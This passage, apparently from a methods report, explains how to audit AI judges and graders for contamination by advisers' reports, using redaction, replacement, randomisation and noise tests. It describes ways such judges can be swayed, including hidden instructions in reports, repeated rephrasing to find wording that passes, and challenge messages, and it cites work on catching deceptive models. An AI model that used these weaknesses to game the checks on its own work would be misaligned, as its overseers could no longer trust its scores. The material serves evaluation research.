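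A panel with correlated errors can still be more accurate than any of its members. This was true of the panel in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for e-commerce data and had about 2.6 effective votes by the same formula. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. An auditor who gets the same verdict from nine AI judges that haven't read the forecast should give it roughly the weight of two independent opinions.

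### Labels from other parties' reports

A company can also score each adviser against the other advisers' reports, without using a grader. In one of Della Penna's examples, several advisers each observe the same yes-or-no fact with some chance of error, and the label for each adviser is the majority answer of the rest. An adviser's own report doesn't affect its label, so the leakage is zero by construction. Suppose each adviser is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority of a large group is then almost always right, so an honest adviser matches it about 70% of the time and one who reverses the answer matches it about 30% of the time. Honest advisers therefore score higher, even though nobody has verified the fact.

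The label rewards advisers for agreeing, even when they are wrong. If every adviser has read the new platform's brochure, they may all forecast minor clean-up, and the label will record a success whatever happened to the reporting module. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study this problem with students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but its length and grammatical mistakes are obvious at a glance. If everyone else grades by length, a student who wants to match their grades should do the same.

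They prove that when such low-effort signals exist, no scheme that relies only on the graders' reports, without knowing in advance how the graders' information is distributed, can guarantee that honest grading is the most rewarding arrangement for everyone. They propose having a teaching assistant regrade a random sample of essays. Students earn a reward for agreeing with the assistant on those essays and a fixed reward on the rest. This requires fewer checks than every applicable scheme they knew of that combines the assistant's grades with rewards for peer agreement.

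Later schemes try to resist signals that take little effort to observe. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) describes one by Kong and Schoenebeck that rewards careful graders for also predicting what careless graders will say. It assumes that careful graders can see everything the careless ones see. Peers may also know more than they can report on the form. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that schemes that reward honest yes-or-no answers in a simple model generally stop doing so when people's beliefs vary in strength, because those near the borderline may gain by misreporting.

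Peer comparison has nevertheless worked well in some AI experiments. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction, which scores a model's answer by how much it helps another model, the "expert", predict a third model's answer. With this score as the reward, an 8-billion-parameter model recovered most of the truthfulness it had lost in malicious training, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size.

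The method's guarantee assumes either that all the models start from the same beliefs or that the pool is large and diverse. Kohli's results suggest that a diverse pool may be hard to find. The proof also assumes that each model has a single private answer, which it either reports or distorts. Gao and colleagues challenge this kind of assumption.

The first adviser can also influence a peer label indirectly, if the second adviser reads the first one's forecast before writing their own. The measured leakage is still zero, because the definition holds the other advisers' evidence fixed. One adviser operating under several names could exploit this.

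### An outcome observed directly

The company could avoid most of these difficulties with a fixed test, such as whether the new platform completes an invoice run by midnight on 30 June. Della Penna treats such direct verification as the easy case, but it may measure only part of what the company cares about. Suppose 80% of migrations meet the deadline, but graders who have seen no forecast pass only 50%, because they also consider outages and unfinished modules. The 30-point gap then comes from the different definitions of success, not from the forecasts.

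The outcome is also a single event rather than a distribution. The grader's 70% pass rate differs from it by 0.30 if the migration met the deadline and by 0.70 if it missed, and neither figure measures influence. An auditor needs many comparable projects, and if forecasts raise some verdicts and lower others, these effects can cancel out in the average. The advice may even have changed the outcome, as happened with the doctors' prognoses.

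Even a narrow outcome can help an auditor choose between the other references. On projects where the invoice test gives a clear answer, the auditor can check whether the blank, the ghost or the second grader comes closest to it. A reference that does badly on these projects is unlikely to do better on harder ones, although the one that does best may not remain the best.

### Why the choice comes first

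In our examples, the optimistic forecast has a leakage of 0.40 against the blank, 0.25 against the stricter second grader, 0.10 against the half-and-half ghost, and zero against a ghost that always draws the optimistic forecast. An auditor who sees these figures before choosing a comparison can accuse the adviser or clear them without altering any data. Even a neutral auditor will tend to understate the influence if they prefer the smallest of several noisy estimates.

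There is also a mathematical reason to fix the ghost before reading the adviser's report. Its label has to be independent of that report, so the proof no longer applies if an auditor picks the weights after reading it. Della Penna requires the institution to commit to its reference in advance, and points out that without such a reference there is no leakage figure to estimate. An auditor can then measure only the distance between the labels that different reports produce.

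The auditor should record the grader and the model version, the evidence in the file, and either the wording of the blank or the list of forecasts with their probabilities. The auditor can also reasonably commit to two references and publish both results. If the blank gives 0.40 and a ghost gives 0.10, the grader may be reacting to the absence of a forecast. The auditor can test this by changing the note that explains why the forecast is missing.

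## Removing the report: redaction tests

In a redaction test, a grader judges the same item twice, once with the report and once with all or part of it removed. Della Penna proposes it as one way to estimate leakage, and other researchers have run similar tests on AI judges and on models that answer questions. The test takes little work, since the auditor mainly has to delete something, but its results are easy to misread. A deletion can change a verdict for reasons unrelated to contamination, and the report may have swayed the grader even if the verdict stays the same.

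### How to run the test

Suppose the company wants to know whether its grader depends on the adviser's forecasts. The auditor first chooses the items, say 200 finished migrations, without looking at the verdicts. Many should be close calls, because a forecast is unlikely to change the verdict on a project that plainly succeeded. The auditor then freezes the grader by fixing its model version, instructions, rubric and sampling settings. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) stored a hash of their rubric and settings, a short fingerprint that would reveal any later edit.

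Next, the auditor makes two copies of each project file and removes the forecast from one of them. The company's decision, the other advisers' reports and the server logs stay in both, in the same order. The auditor also has to remove traces of the forecast elsewhere in that copy, such as an email that begins "As the adviser predicted". But the same email may be the only record that the reporting module was postponed. The gap can also affect the grader, as the empty forecast page did earlier. Sridhar and colleagues found that this kind of distortion depends strongly on how much of the input is missing, so the effect of deleting ten pages isn't directly comparable with that of deleting one sentence.

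The grader judges the two copies in separate sessions, and the auditor compares the verdicts project by project. Suppose the 200 migrations come out like this:

| | Pass without the forecast | Fail without the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass with the forecast** | 90 | 30 |
| **Fail with the forecast** | 10 | 70 |

The pass rate is 60% with the forecasts and 50% without them. McNemar's test, the usual one for such data, uses only the 40 projects whose verdicts changed, because the other 160 provide no evidence about the direction of the effect. If removing a forecast were equally likely to change a verdict in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time. Some of the 40 changes are probably ordinary inconsistency, which the auditor can estimate by having identical files graded twice. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasts need separate tables because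 their effects could cancel out.

Using the same projects twice also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the 10-point difference is about 3.1 points, but it would be about 5.0 if the auditor had used two separate sets of 200 projects. Projects that share a team or client may resemble each other, in which case the auditor should treat each group as a unit. Yan and colleagues did this by resampling whole tasks instead of single attempts.

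*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how an unpaired figure can make a judge seem to detect faults it cannot see. Mohammadi planted faults in correct runs of an automated support desk, and some of these faults left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of those faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. But the request and reply were the same in the clean run each faulty run came from, and the judge flagged the clean runs just as often, so the paired difference was zero. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it flagged all the faults of these types and none of 100 clean runs.

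### One judge with four levels of access

Yan and colleagues studied how an AI judge's ratings change with what the judge is shown. Their agents had to write a software test that exposes a known bug. The agents could run their test on the faulty code but had no access to the repair. Three models made 1,255 attempts at 158 tasks, and the researchers kept a full record, or trajectory, of each attempt.

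They scored the ratings against an outcome that neither the agents nor the judge could see. A submitted test succeeded if it failed on the faulty code, passed once the real fix was in place, gave the same result in a second run, and still failed after an unrelated change to the code. Only 208 of the attempts (16.6%) succeeded.

The main judge, the model Qwen3-32B, rated each trajectory on five qualities, and the researchers averaged the five ratings. They measured how well the judge distinguished successes from failures using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

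| What the judge saw | AUC | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The trajectory | 0.728 | |
| The trajectory and the real fix | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to +0.043) |
| The trajectory and the final verdict | 0.831 | +0.103 (+0.061 to +0.149) |
| The trajectory without raw tool outputs | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to +0.050) |

The "final verdict" was the result of running the submitted test on the faulty code, not the hidden outcome. A developer would normally know this result. It made the judge's ratings much more accurate because a test that doesn't fail on the faulty code can't succeed by the hidden standard, which rules out 533 of the 1,255 attempts. When Yan and colleagues combined the original ratings with the final verdict in a simple statistical model, they got an AUC of 0.820, nearly as high as 0.831. The judge may therefore have done little more than add the verdict to its original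 assessment.

The more accurate ratings were still contaminated. They were supposed to measure the quality of the agent's work separately from its result, but after the disclosure they no longer did. A team that used both the rating and the verdict would partly count the same fact twice.

Showing the judge the real fix made no clear difference, which surprised the researchers. Reference solutions can still affect judgements in other settings, however. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges that check the values an AI agent passes to a software tool. When the reference text named a wrong value instead of the right one and everything else stayed the same, four judges on two benchmarks accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. A correct reference may agree with what a judge would have concluded anyway, so adding or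 removing it can fail to show how closely the judge follows it.

Removing the raw tool outputs made no clear difference either, though the interval includes a loss of 0.07. A smaller, 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family lost 0.047 without the outputs, and the interval excluded zero. On the same 1,151 trajectories, the main judge gained a statistically insignificant 0.023. An auditor therefore can't assume that a redaction result for one judge holds for another.

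Yan and colleagues warn against reading too much into the main judge's steadiness. Without the tool outputs, the judge still had the agent's own account of its work and may have based its ratings on that. The experiment removed the outside evidence (the tool outputs) and kept the report (the agent's account). A test for contamination should keep the evidence and remove the report, which none of the four conditions did. Li's experiment with coding agents came closer, since its judges read the patch with and without the agent's final message.

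AUC is also a poor measure of influence, because it depends only on how the judge ranks the attempts. If the agents' accounts had raised every rating by one point, the ranking and the AUC would have been the same. An auditor measuring influence should compare the ratings themselves.

### Names, evidence and recall

Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, used redaction to test what a model relies on when it answers biology questions. In one test, the model received a dossier of mostly genetic evidence for each of 286 gene-disease pairs and had to predict whether a drug programme that had completed mid-stage (Phase II) trials went on to the next stage. If the model recognised the gene and the disease, it could also have used information about the drug programme from its training.

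| Condition | What changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As written | Nothing | 78.3% |
| Blind | Meaningless codes replaced the names | 53.1% |
| Delete | A note that there was no evidence replaced the dossier | 83.6% |
| Placebo | Another pair's evidence replaced the dossier | Lower than with no dossier |
| Recall | The model had to state the recorded outcome, with no dossier | 83.6% of the 238 pairs it answered |

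Always giving the more common answer would have been right 52.1% of the time, so the blinded model had almost no useful information. Deleting the dossier, however, raised accuracy by about five points. These results suggest, but don't prove, that the model relied on the names and ignored the evidence.

The recall results partly support this. On the 238 pairs for which the model stated an outcome from memory, that outcome matched its prediction 93.7% of the time. The model could also give rough figures for how many drug programmes a commercial database listed for a pair, which is hard to work out from biology. But Brilli and Georgila found no significant link between recognising a particular pair and predicting it correctly. Blinding also removed the gene names that help the model interpret the numbers in the dossier, as well as a route to the recorded answer. The 25-point fall therefore shows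 that the model depended on the names, but doesn't show why.

Deleting a dossier removes its content, but also shortens the prompt, changes its format and removes a section that the model might have used simply because it was there. A placebo replaces the content but keeps a section of the same kind. Comparing the real dossier with a placebo therefore shows whether the content matters. Comparing a placebo with no dossier mainly shows whether having a dossier matters, although the placebo's wrong content can also mislead the model.

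In this experiment, the real dossier, the placebo and a dossier with scrambled numbers all lowered accuracy compared with no dossier, possibly because having any dossier was a problem. The real dossier contained very little information, so replacing it with a placebo couldn't show whether the model being tested would have used good evidence. A statistical model trained on the dossier's genetic data was right 49.5% of the time on these pairs, slightly worse than always giving the more common answer. Brilli and Georgila recommend that a placebo replace material known to be informative.

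Brilli and Georgila also ran a positive control, which checks whether a test can detect an effect known to exist. They added a line that stated an answer and was right 95% of the time, and accuracy rose to 96.2%. When the line was unrelated to the correct answer, accuracy was 47.9%. The model followed the line at least 99% of the time in both cases. An auditor of the billing grader could similarly plant a blatant message, such as an instruction to pass the project, and check that the audit detects its effect. Detecting it would not prove that the audit can detect the effect of a subtle phrase like "minor clean-up", and Brilli and Georgila make the same reservation about their own control.

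Their main analysis, which also gave the clearest result, used 96 questions about biology papers, each with a passage containing the answer. They either hid the names or left them in, and separately removed more and more words from the passage.

| Words removed from the passage | Accuracy with names | Accuracy without names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.0 points |
| 33% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 1.0 |
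| 66% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 53.1% | 39.6% | 13.5 |

The names had no effect when the passage was complete, but their effect grew as more of it was removed. Forecasts could easily work the same way. A grader with full server logs may ignore the forecast, while one with half the logs may rely on it heavily. An audit that uses only well-documented projects would miss this, so auditors should test projects as poorly documented as those the grader normally sees.

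### When removal takes away useful evidence

If a grader becomes less accurate after a redaction, the redaction may have removed information it needed. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example. A user wanted to know what people typically pay to build another storey on their home, and an AI assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

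Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a larger set of claims, with and without the source text. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims that a judge flags and the share of sound claims that it leaves alone. Chance is 50%. The judges scored between 77.5% and 79.5% with the source and between 56.5% and 58.7% without it. This heavy dependence on the source is not contamination, because the judges' job was to check claims against it.

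Removing correct material can also make a judge better. When the judge was checking news summaries, seeing the article improved its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article undid 82% of that improvement. So an auditor can't tell whether a passage was true or relevant just from whether accuracy rose or fell when it was removed.

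If the auditor knows the true outcome for some items, they can learn more by looking at successes and failures separately. Suppose that 50 migrations succeeded and 50 failed, and that one adviser predicts success every time, in persuasive language, while another supplies accurate facts about each project.

| What the grader read | Successes passed | Failures passed | Overall pass rate | Accuracy |
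|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 55% | 75% |
| The persuasive report | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70% | 70% |
| The informative report | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 55% | 85% |

The persuasive report raises the pass rate for successes and failures alike. The informative report helps the grader tell them apart, so the grader passes more of the successes and fewer of the failures. These two changes cancel out in the overall pass rate, and an auditor who looked only at that rate would conclude that the grader had ignored the report. Most real reports both persuade and inform, so for them this comparison shows only which effect is larger.

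When the outcomes are unknown, the auditor can restore the report's facts without its wording, as with the finance director's email. A short extract may be enough. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source kept 98% of its ability to find errors. Someone still has to choose the facts, however, and Della Penna warns that extracting claims from a report can discard useful nuance.

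### When the redacted file still reveals the report

It is hard to remove a piece of information completely without removing much else. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) measured how much sensitive and harmless information different redaction methods removed from 514 essays and emails, broken down into 8,053 separate facts. Masking sensitive words removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts, depending on the model that chose the words. The most thorough method, in which a model rewrote the text twice, removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts but preserved only 37.6% of the harmless ones. An auditor who used this method on a project file would confuse the effect of losing the forecast with the effect of losing most of the file.

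Even after explicit signs of an attribute are removed, a computer may be able to infer it from the remaining text. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied applications to a master's programme in public policy. They converted the documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text, and trained a model to predict each applicant's gender from them. Given one man's application and one woman's, chosen at random, the model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time (its AUC). When they replaced names, pronouns, titles and other explicit signs of gender with neutral versions and repeated the test, the figure was still 81.3%.

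Isley and colleagues redacted signs of gender by having one language model mark them and another look for any the first had missed, and they reviewed the few unresolved cases by hand. They deliberately left in professions and interests that are more common among one gender, such as nursing or engineering, because removing them would have removed much of what an admissions officer needs to know.

Such a redaction can easily pass an audit. Suppose an auditor takes one application, makes a version with a man's name and pronouns and another with a woman's, and redacts both. The two redacted texts are identical, so any grader will treat them the same on average, and the measured bias will be zero. But a model trained on past scores that favoured men could still learn to reward details that are more common in men's applications. The audit shows only that the markers it swapped no longer matter.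 Similarly, if a grader passes a migration both with and without the forecast, it may have inferred the adviser's prediction from the rest of the file.

Auditors can check whether a redaction worked by asking another model to guess what they removed. When Brilli and Georgila did this with their blinded prompts, the model identified the gene in only 2 of 72 attempts. It succeeded in 114 of 120 attempts with another version, which replaced each gene's name with a description of what the gene does, so that version hid very little. A failed guess is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a better guesser might have succeeded. A successful guess shows that the information is still available, but not that the grader uses it.

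For the billing project, the guesser should compare only projects with the same staffing, because the company's staffing decision may legitimately reflect the forecast. If the guesser can still tell optimistic forecasts from pessimistic ones, the files probably contain other traces of the forecasts.

Redaction can also miss an influence when the report makes the same point twice. LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026), in *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, had a model reconstruct 61 theorems from the text that came before them. They divided this text into six components, such as definitions and conditions, and an AI judge scored how closely each attempt matched the real theorem. The average score was 0.607 with all six components. Removing any one component lowered the score by at most 0.087, which was not statistically significant after correction for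 multiple comparisons. Yet the best score with only one component was 0.457.

If a forecast promises "minor clean-up" in both its summary and its risk table, deleting either section may leave the verdict unchanged, because the grader still reads the promise in the other. An auditor who tests the sections one at a time could conclude that neither matters. It is better to remove the whole report first, and to look for the responsible part only if the verdicts change.

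The opposite shortcut, showing the grader only the report, can also fail. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives examples from a task in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. In one, the model saw only the second sentence, about a crying child, and gave the wrong answer. Adding one word from the first sentence, "camera", was enough for it to find similar training examples with the right label, although the word gives almost no information about whether the sentences conflict. Similarly, "minor clean-up" may have no effect on a grader who reads only the forecast, but may sway one who has just found an unfinished module in the log.

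## Replacing the report and allowing for ordinary noise

When an auditor removes a forecast, the grader may react to the gap. Replacing the forecast with another one keeps the file looking complete, and Della Penna suggests this as another way to estimate leakage. But AI judges sometimes change their verdicts after almost any edit, so the auditor has to show that the new forecast changed more verdicts than a harmless edit would have, or that it shifted them in a particular direction.

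### What to put in the report's place

The meaning of a changed verdict depends on the replacement.

| What the grader reads instead | What a changed verdict suggests |
|---|---|
| A forecast with the opposite conclusion | The grader follows the prediction |
| Another adviser's forecast for the same project | The grader responds to something about the adviser, their evidence or their style |
| The same forecast in different words | The grader is sensitive to wording |
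| The same forecast with a random claimed score | The grader follows the score |

An opposite forecast is the most direct test but is hard to write well. If the original forecast is "minor clean-up" and the replacement is a warning about a missing database driver, the grader gets new evidence as well as a new prediction. Keeping the facts the same and reversing only the conclusion is better, even if some forecasts then read a little oddly.

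Another adviser's forecast is a realistic replacement because someone actually wrote it, but it differs from the original in many ways. An auditor who suspects that reputation matters can instead swap only the advisers' names.

Rewording a report can serve as a harmless control or as a test itself. One experiment Della Penna proposes keeps the report's factual content fixed and varies its presentation, its order and any instructions hidden in it. A robust system should produce the same label each time.

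The auditor could pick a score at random and add a line saying that an earlier reviewer gave the migration that score, such as 2 out of 5. A random score has no connection with quality, so if the grader's verdicts follow it, the score itself is influencing them. Agreement with a real reviewer's score wouldn't show this, because the grader might agree with it and be right.

### Why the auditor should draw lots

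Suppose the graders are people, so each of twelve close-call migrations can be graded only once. The auditor prepares an optimistic and a pessimistic forecast for each migration, then randomly picks six to get the optimistic one. The other six get the pessimistic one. The graders pass all six migrations with optimistic forecasts, but only two of the six with pessimistic forecasts.

If the forecasts had no influence, the same eight projects would have passed however the lots had fallen. There are 924 ways to choose six projects out of twelve, and the draw made all of them equally likely. In only 28 of them do all six chosen projects come from the eight that passed. An auditor who had predicted that optimistic forecasts would help can therefore calculate the chance of such a result without any influence:

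28 / 924 = 3.0%.

This randomisation test is exact and needs no model of how the graders think. Some graders may be stricter than others, some projects may be very weak, and a grader may be in a bad mood one day. None of this affects the calculation, because the only randomness it uses is the auditor's own draw. With hundreds of projects there are too many possible draws to list, so a computer samples a few thousand of them.

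The test is no longer exact if the auditor adjusts the assignment by hand, for example by swapping a forecast that looks odd in its file. Missing verdicts can also make it inexact. If a pessimistic forecast makes an AI judge more likely to return an unusable answer, the projects with usable answers are no longer a random selection. The auditor should count the unusable answers separately for each forecast, or treat "no usable answer" as a verdict.

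A small probability shows that the forecasts influenced some of the verdicts, but it doesn't show how many or by how much.

### A random earlier score

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) used random scores to test eight AI judges. They prepared 20 decent but unexceptional texts, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

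In one condition, the judge received only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. In a second, it also received a note that the text was a revision. In the third, it received the note, an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. Every judge scored every text 100 times in each condition at each of four temperature settings. Of the 192,000 gradings, 185,271 produced a usable score.

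| Judge | Change in score when the earlier score was shown (95% interval) | Change in acceptance rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −5.7 |
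| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to +0.038) | +4.2 |

Scores fell for seven of the eight judges, although for two of them the interval only just excludes zero. The increases in acceptance for the last two judges could easily be due to chance. A small change in score can change the acceptance rate a lot when many scores are close to the threshold. Gemma's average score fell by much less than the smallest Llama model's, but its acceptance rate fell by more.

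The average effect was −0.05 for code review, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 for the other kinds of text. This fits Li's experiment, in which the agents' messages had no clear effect on judges who could read the code.

Most of the effect may come from the presence of an earlier score and not from its size. On one creative-writing text, the probability that GPT-4.1 would give a score beginning with 4 instead of 5 rose from 7.4% without an earlier score to almost 100% with one. It was nearly the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Adding an earlier score produced a total variation distance of about 0.93, although the average score fell by only 0.64. An auditor who only exchanged one earlier score for another would have found almost no effect on this text. On a summarisation text, however, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. It is therefore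 worth comparing different earlier scores with each other and with no earlier score.

The whole effect can't be attributed to the earlier score, because the attempt number appeared with it. The experiment also used only low earlier scores, so it doesn't show whether a high one would raise a grade, which is the effect most advisers would want. And the judges couldn't know that the scores were random. A grader who learns that a colleague rejected an earlier draft might reasonably look harder for faults. Even so, a developer would be wrong to treat such gradings as independent opinions.

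Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar effect in a company's checks of messaging campaigns, using 441 cases that people had already labelled. An older model had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it worked alone, but only 11.3% when it was shown the older model's wrong label. For the 219 cases that the older model had got right, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. In 17 of the 167 cases it had classified correctly on its own, GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label.

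The researchers tried two remedies, with disappointing or mixed results. They asked the judge to reason through each criterion before scoring, and they told it to disregard earlier scores and other information about revisions. On the summarisation text, the earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with the step-by-step reasoning and 0.46 with the warning. The warning stopped the judge from following the size of the earlier score, but the judge still marked the text down because there was one. The warning worked better on the company's data, where the wrong label no longer changed average accuracy. Leaving the earlier score out is the simplest protection if the workflow allows it.

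Developers have since replaced all eight models, and current judges may react more or less strongly. Because these eight differed from one another, it is worth repeating the test on any new judge, and the design is easy to repeat.

### When any edit can change the verdict

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a replacement test can mislead. The researchers gave the model DeepSeek-R1 a set of 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they left the gender alone and paraphrased a sentence. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, though the first rate would look like worrying evidence of gender bias on its own.

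Any edit that changes the gender also changes the wording, and the wording itself may affect the model's response. The same is true of forecasts. When an auditor replaces "minor clean-up" with "a serious overrun", the prediction and the wording both change, so either could affect the grader's judgement.

Yang and colleagues therefore compare every targeted edit with a harmless one of about the same size, because the size of an edit can itself affect the results. A small Llama model changed its answers to one medical question 6% of the time when they paraphrased 5% of the text, and 14% of the time when they paraphrased 60%. Comparing a long replacement forecast with a one-word paraphrase would make almost any grader look biased.

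Their test works on pairs. For each case, let p be the original text, p′ the version with the targeted edit and p″ the paraphrase, and let d be the distance between the model's answer probabilities for two texts. The test uses the difference

Δ = d(p, p′) − d(p, p″)

and asks whether its average is greater than zero. For example, suppose a grader passes a migration 70% of the time with the original forecast, 58% with the opposite one and 66% with a paraphrase. With total variation as the distance, Δ is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08. (Yang and colleagues mainly use a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.) Probabilities are more informative than verdicts, since a fall from 95% to 85% is a real change that rarely alters a single verdict. Some commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, in which case the auditor has to estimate them from repeated gradings.

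With this control, many apparent effects disappeared. An earlier study had reported that changes in patients' gender and writing style affected AI models' medical decisions. Yang and colleagues repeated it with two Llama models, and five of their 120 tests were significant. All five involved the smaller model and exaggerated, colourful language. In a different study of pain treatment, five demographic effects were significant, but harmless edits produced a matching significant effect for four of them.

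The method can still find a real bias. Yang and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked it for each person's profession. Exchanging the gendered words changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But the changes had a clear direction. Switching a biography to female wording lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. If the model had considered both professions equally likely, that would reduce the chance of "professor" from 50% to about 38%. The model clearly favoured one profession for most biographies, so its answers seldom changed.

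Direction matters especially in an audit of paid advice. Suppose an auditor has 200 migrations graded with the original optimistic forecast, with a paraphrase of it, and with a pessimistic forecast.

| Replacement | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Verdicts changed | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 14 | 14 | 14% | 0 points |
| Pessimistic forecast | 25 | 5 | 15% | −10 points |

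The pessimistic forecast lowered the pass rate by ten points, while the paraphrase did not change it. An auditor who compared only the shares of changed verdicts would miss this difference, because those shares are almost the same. An adviser can benefit much more easily from a shift in a known direction than from random changes.

The paraphrase control can be too strict and hide a real effect if a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning. Sensitivity to wording may also be harmful in this kind of audit. If a grader passes a migration more often after one phrasing of a forecast than after another, the adviser's report is influencing the label, and an adviser who can try twenty phrasings will find the one that works best. The control tests whether the grader follows the forecast's conclusion, so an auditor measuring total leakage should also count the effect of wording.

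### Why the replacement must not depend on the first verdict

An auditor who selects cases by the grader's verdict and then tries to overturn it can find an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose a grader decides 200 close calls by tossing a coin, and passes 100. The auditor inserts pessimistic forecasts into those 100 and has them graded again. Without reading the forecasts, the grader tosses the coin again and fails about 50. The forecasts then appear to have reversed half the verdicts.

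Even a consistent judge can produce a similar illusion. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better of two answers for 100 prompts. Only 2 of the 200 choices changed when they repeated the question, and none changed when they neutrally asked the judges to reconsider. They then challenged each choice with a message in favour of the answer the judge had rejected, and the judges switched 49% of the time. Because there were only two answers, every switch was towards the one the message favoured, whatever caused it. The 49% alone therefore doesn't show that a message can steer a judge to a chosen answer.

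In a further experiment, the researchers chose the favoured answer without regard to the judge's first choice, so about half the messages agreed with the judge. The judges still switched 19.4% of the time, but they ended up with the favoured answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after the neutral request. The messages made the judges change their answers without moving them towards the favoured one. Perhaps the judges treated any challenge as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

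The results of the two experiments aren't fully consistent. If messages that opposed the judge had worked as well in the second experiment as in the first, they alone would have reversed about 24% of all choices, more than the 19.4% observed. The messages probably differed in other ways too, so the first result may not be purely an illusion. For the billing grader, the safe course is to assign the forecasts randomly before anyone sees a verdict, and to include some trials in which the grader just reconsiders the same file.

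### Measuring the ordinary noise

The auditor also needs to measure the judge's ordinary noise, which affects newer models too. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) had Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro decide how difficult 378 actions were in a crisis-simulation game. A fixed dice roll then determined whether each action succeeded. When the judges started from a difficulty in the rulebook and could adjust it, a second run changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes. When they set the difficulty themselves, it changed 14% to 16%. Noise therefore depends on how the judge has to reach its decision as well as on the model, so auditors should measure it under the same instructions as the audit.

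A few repeats are not enough to show that a grader is consistent. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, calculate what follows if a grader repeats the same case n times and never changes its verdict. By a standard formula, the Wilson interval, the upper 95% limit on the true rate of change is

3.84 / (n + 3.84).

After 30 identical verdicts, the true rate of differing verdicts could still be as high as 11.4%. It takes 157 identical verdicts to bring that upper limit below 2.4%. These limits assume that the repeats are independent, which may not be true on a commercial service, for instance if the provider stores and reuses earlier results.

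Repeating the same file measures only part of the noise. In medical experiments by Yang and colleagues, the effect of an edit exceeded the variation between repeated answers in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, the effect could not be distinguished from that of a paraphrase. An audit should therefore include both identical repeats and harmless edits, such as paraphrases.

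### How many projects the auditor needs

Thousands of AI gradings can still be a small sample if they cover few texts. Kapetanovic and colleagues had 8,000 gradings from each judge in each condition, but of only 20 texts. They calculated their intervals by resampling the texts, and the interval for Claude is wide despite the number of gradings because the effect varied so much between texts.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the auditor measures the influence on m projects and repeats each measurement k times. Let s be the standard deviation of the true effect between projects, and e the standard deviation of the noise in one measurement. The standard error of the average effect is then

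√(s²/m + e²/(mk)).

More repeats reduce only the second term. If s and e are both half a point, 400 measurements on each of 20 texts give a standard error of 0.11. One measurement on each of 200 texts gives 0.05, with a fortieth as many measurements. An auditor who treated the 8,000 measurements as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.008, which is about 14 times too small. Repeats are useful for measuring the noise and for studying a particular project, but the auditor needs many projects to draw conclusions about projects in general.

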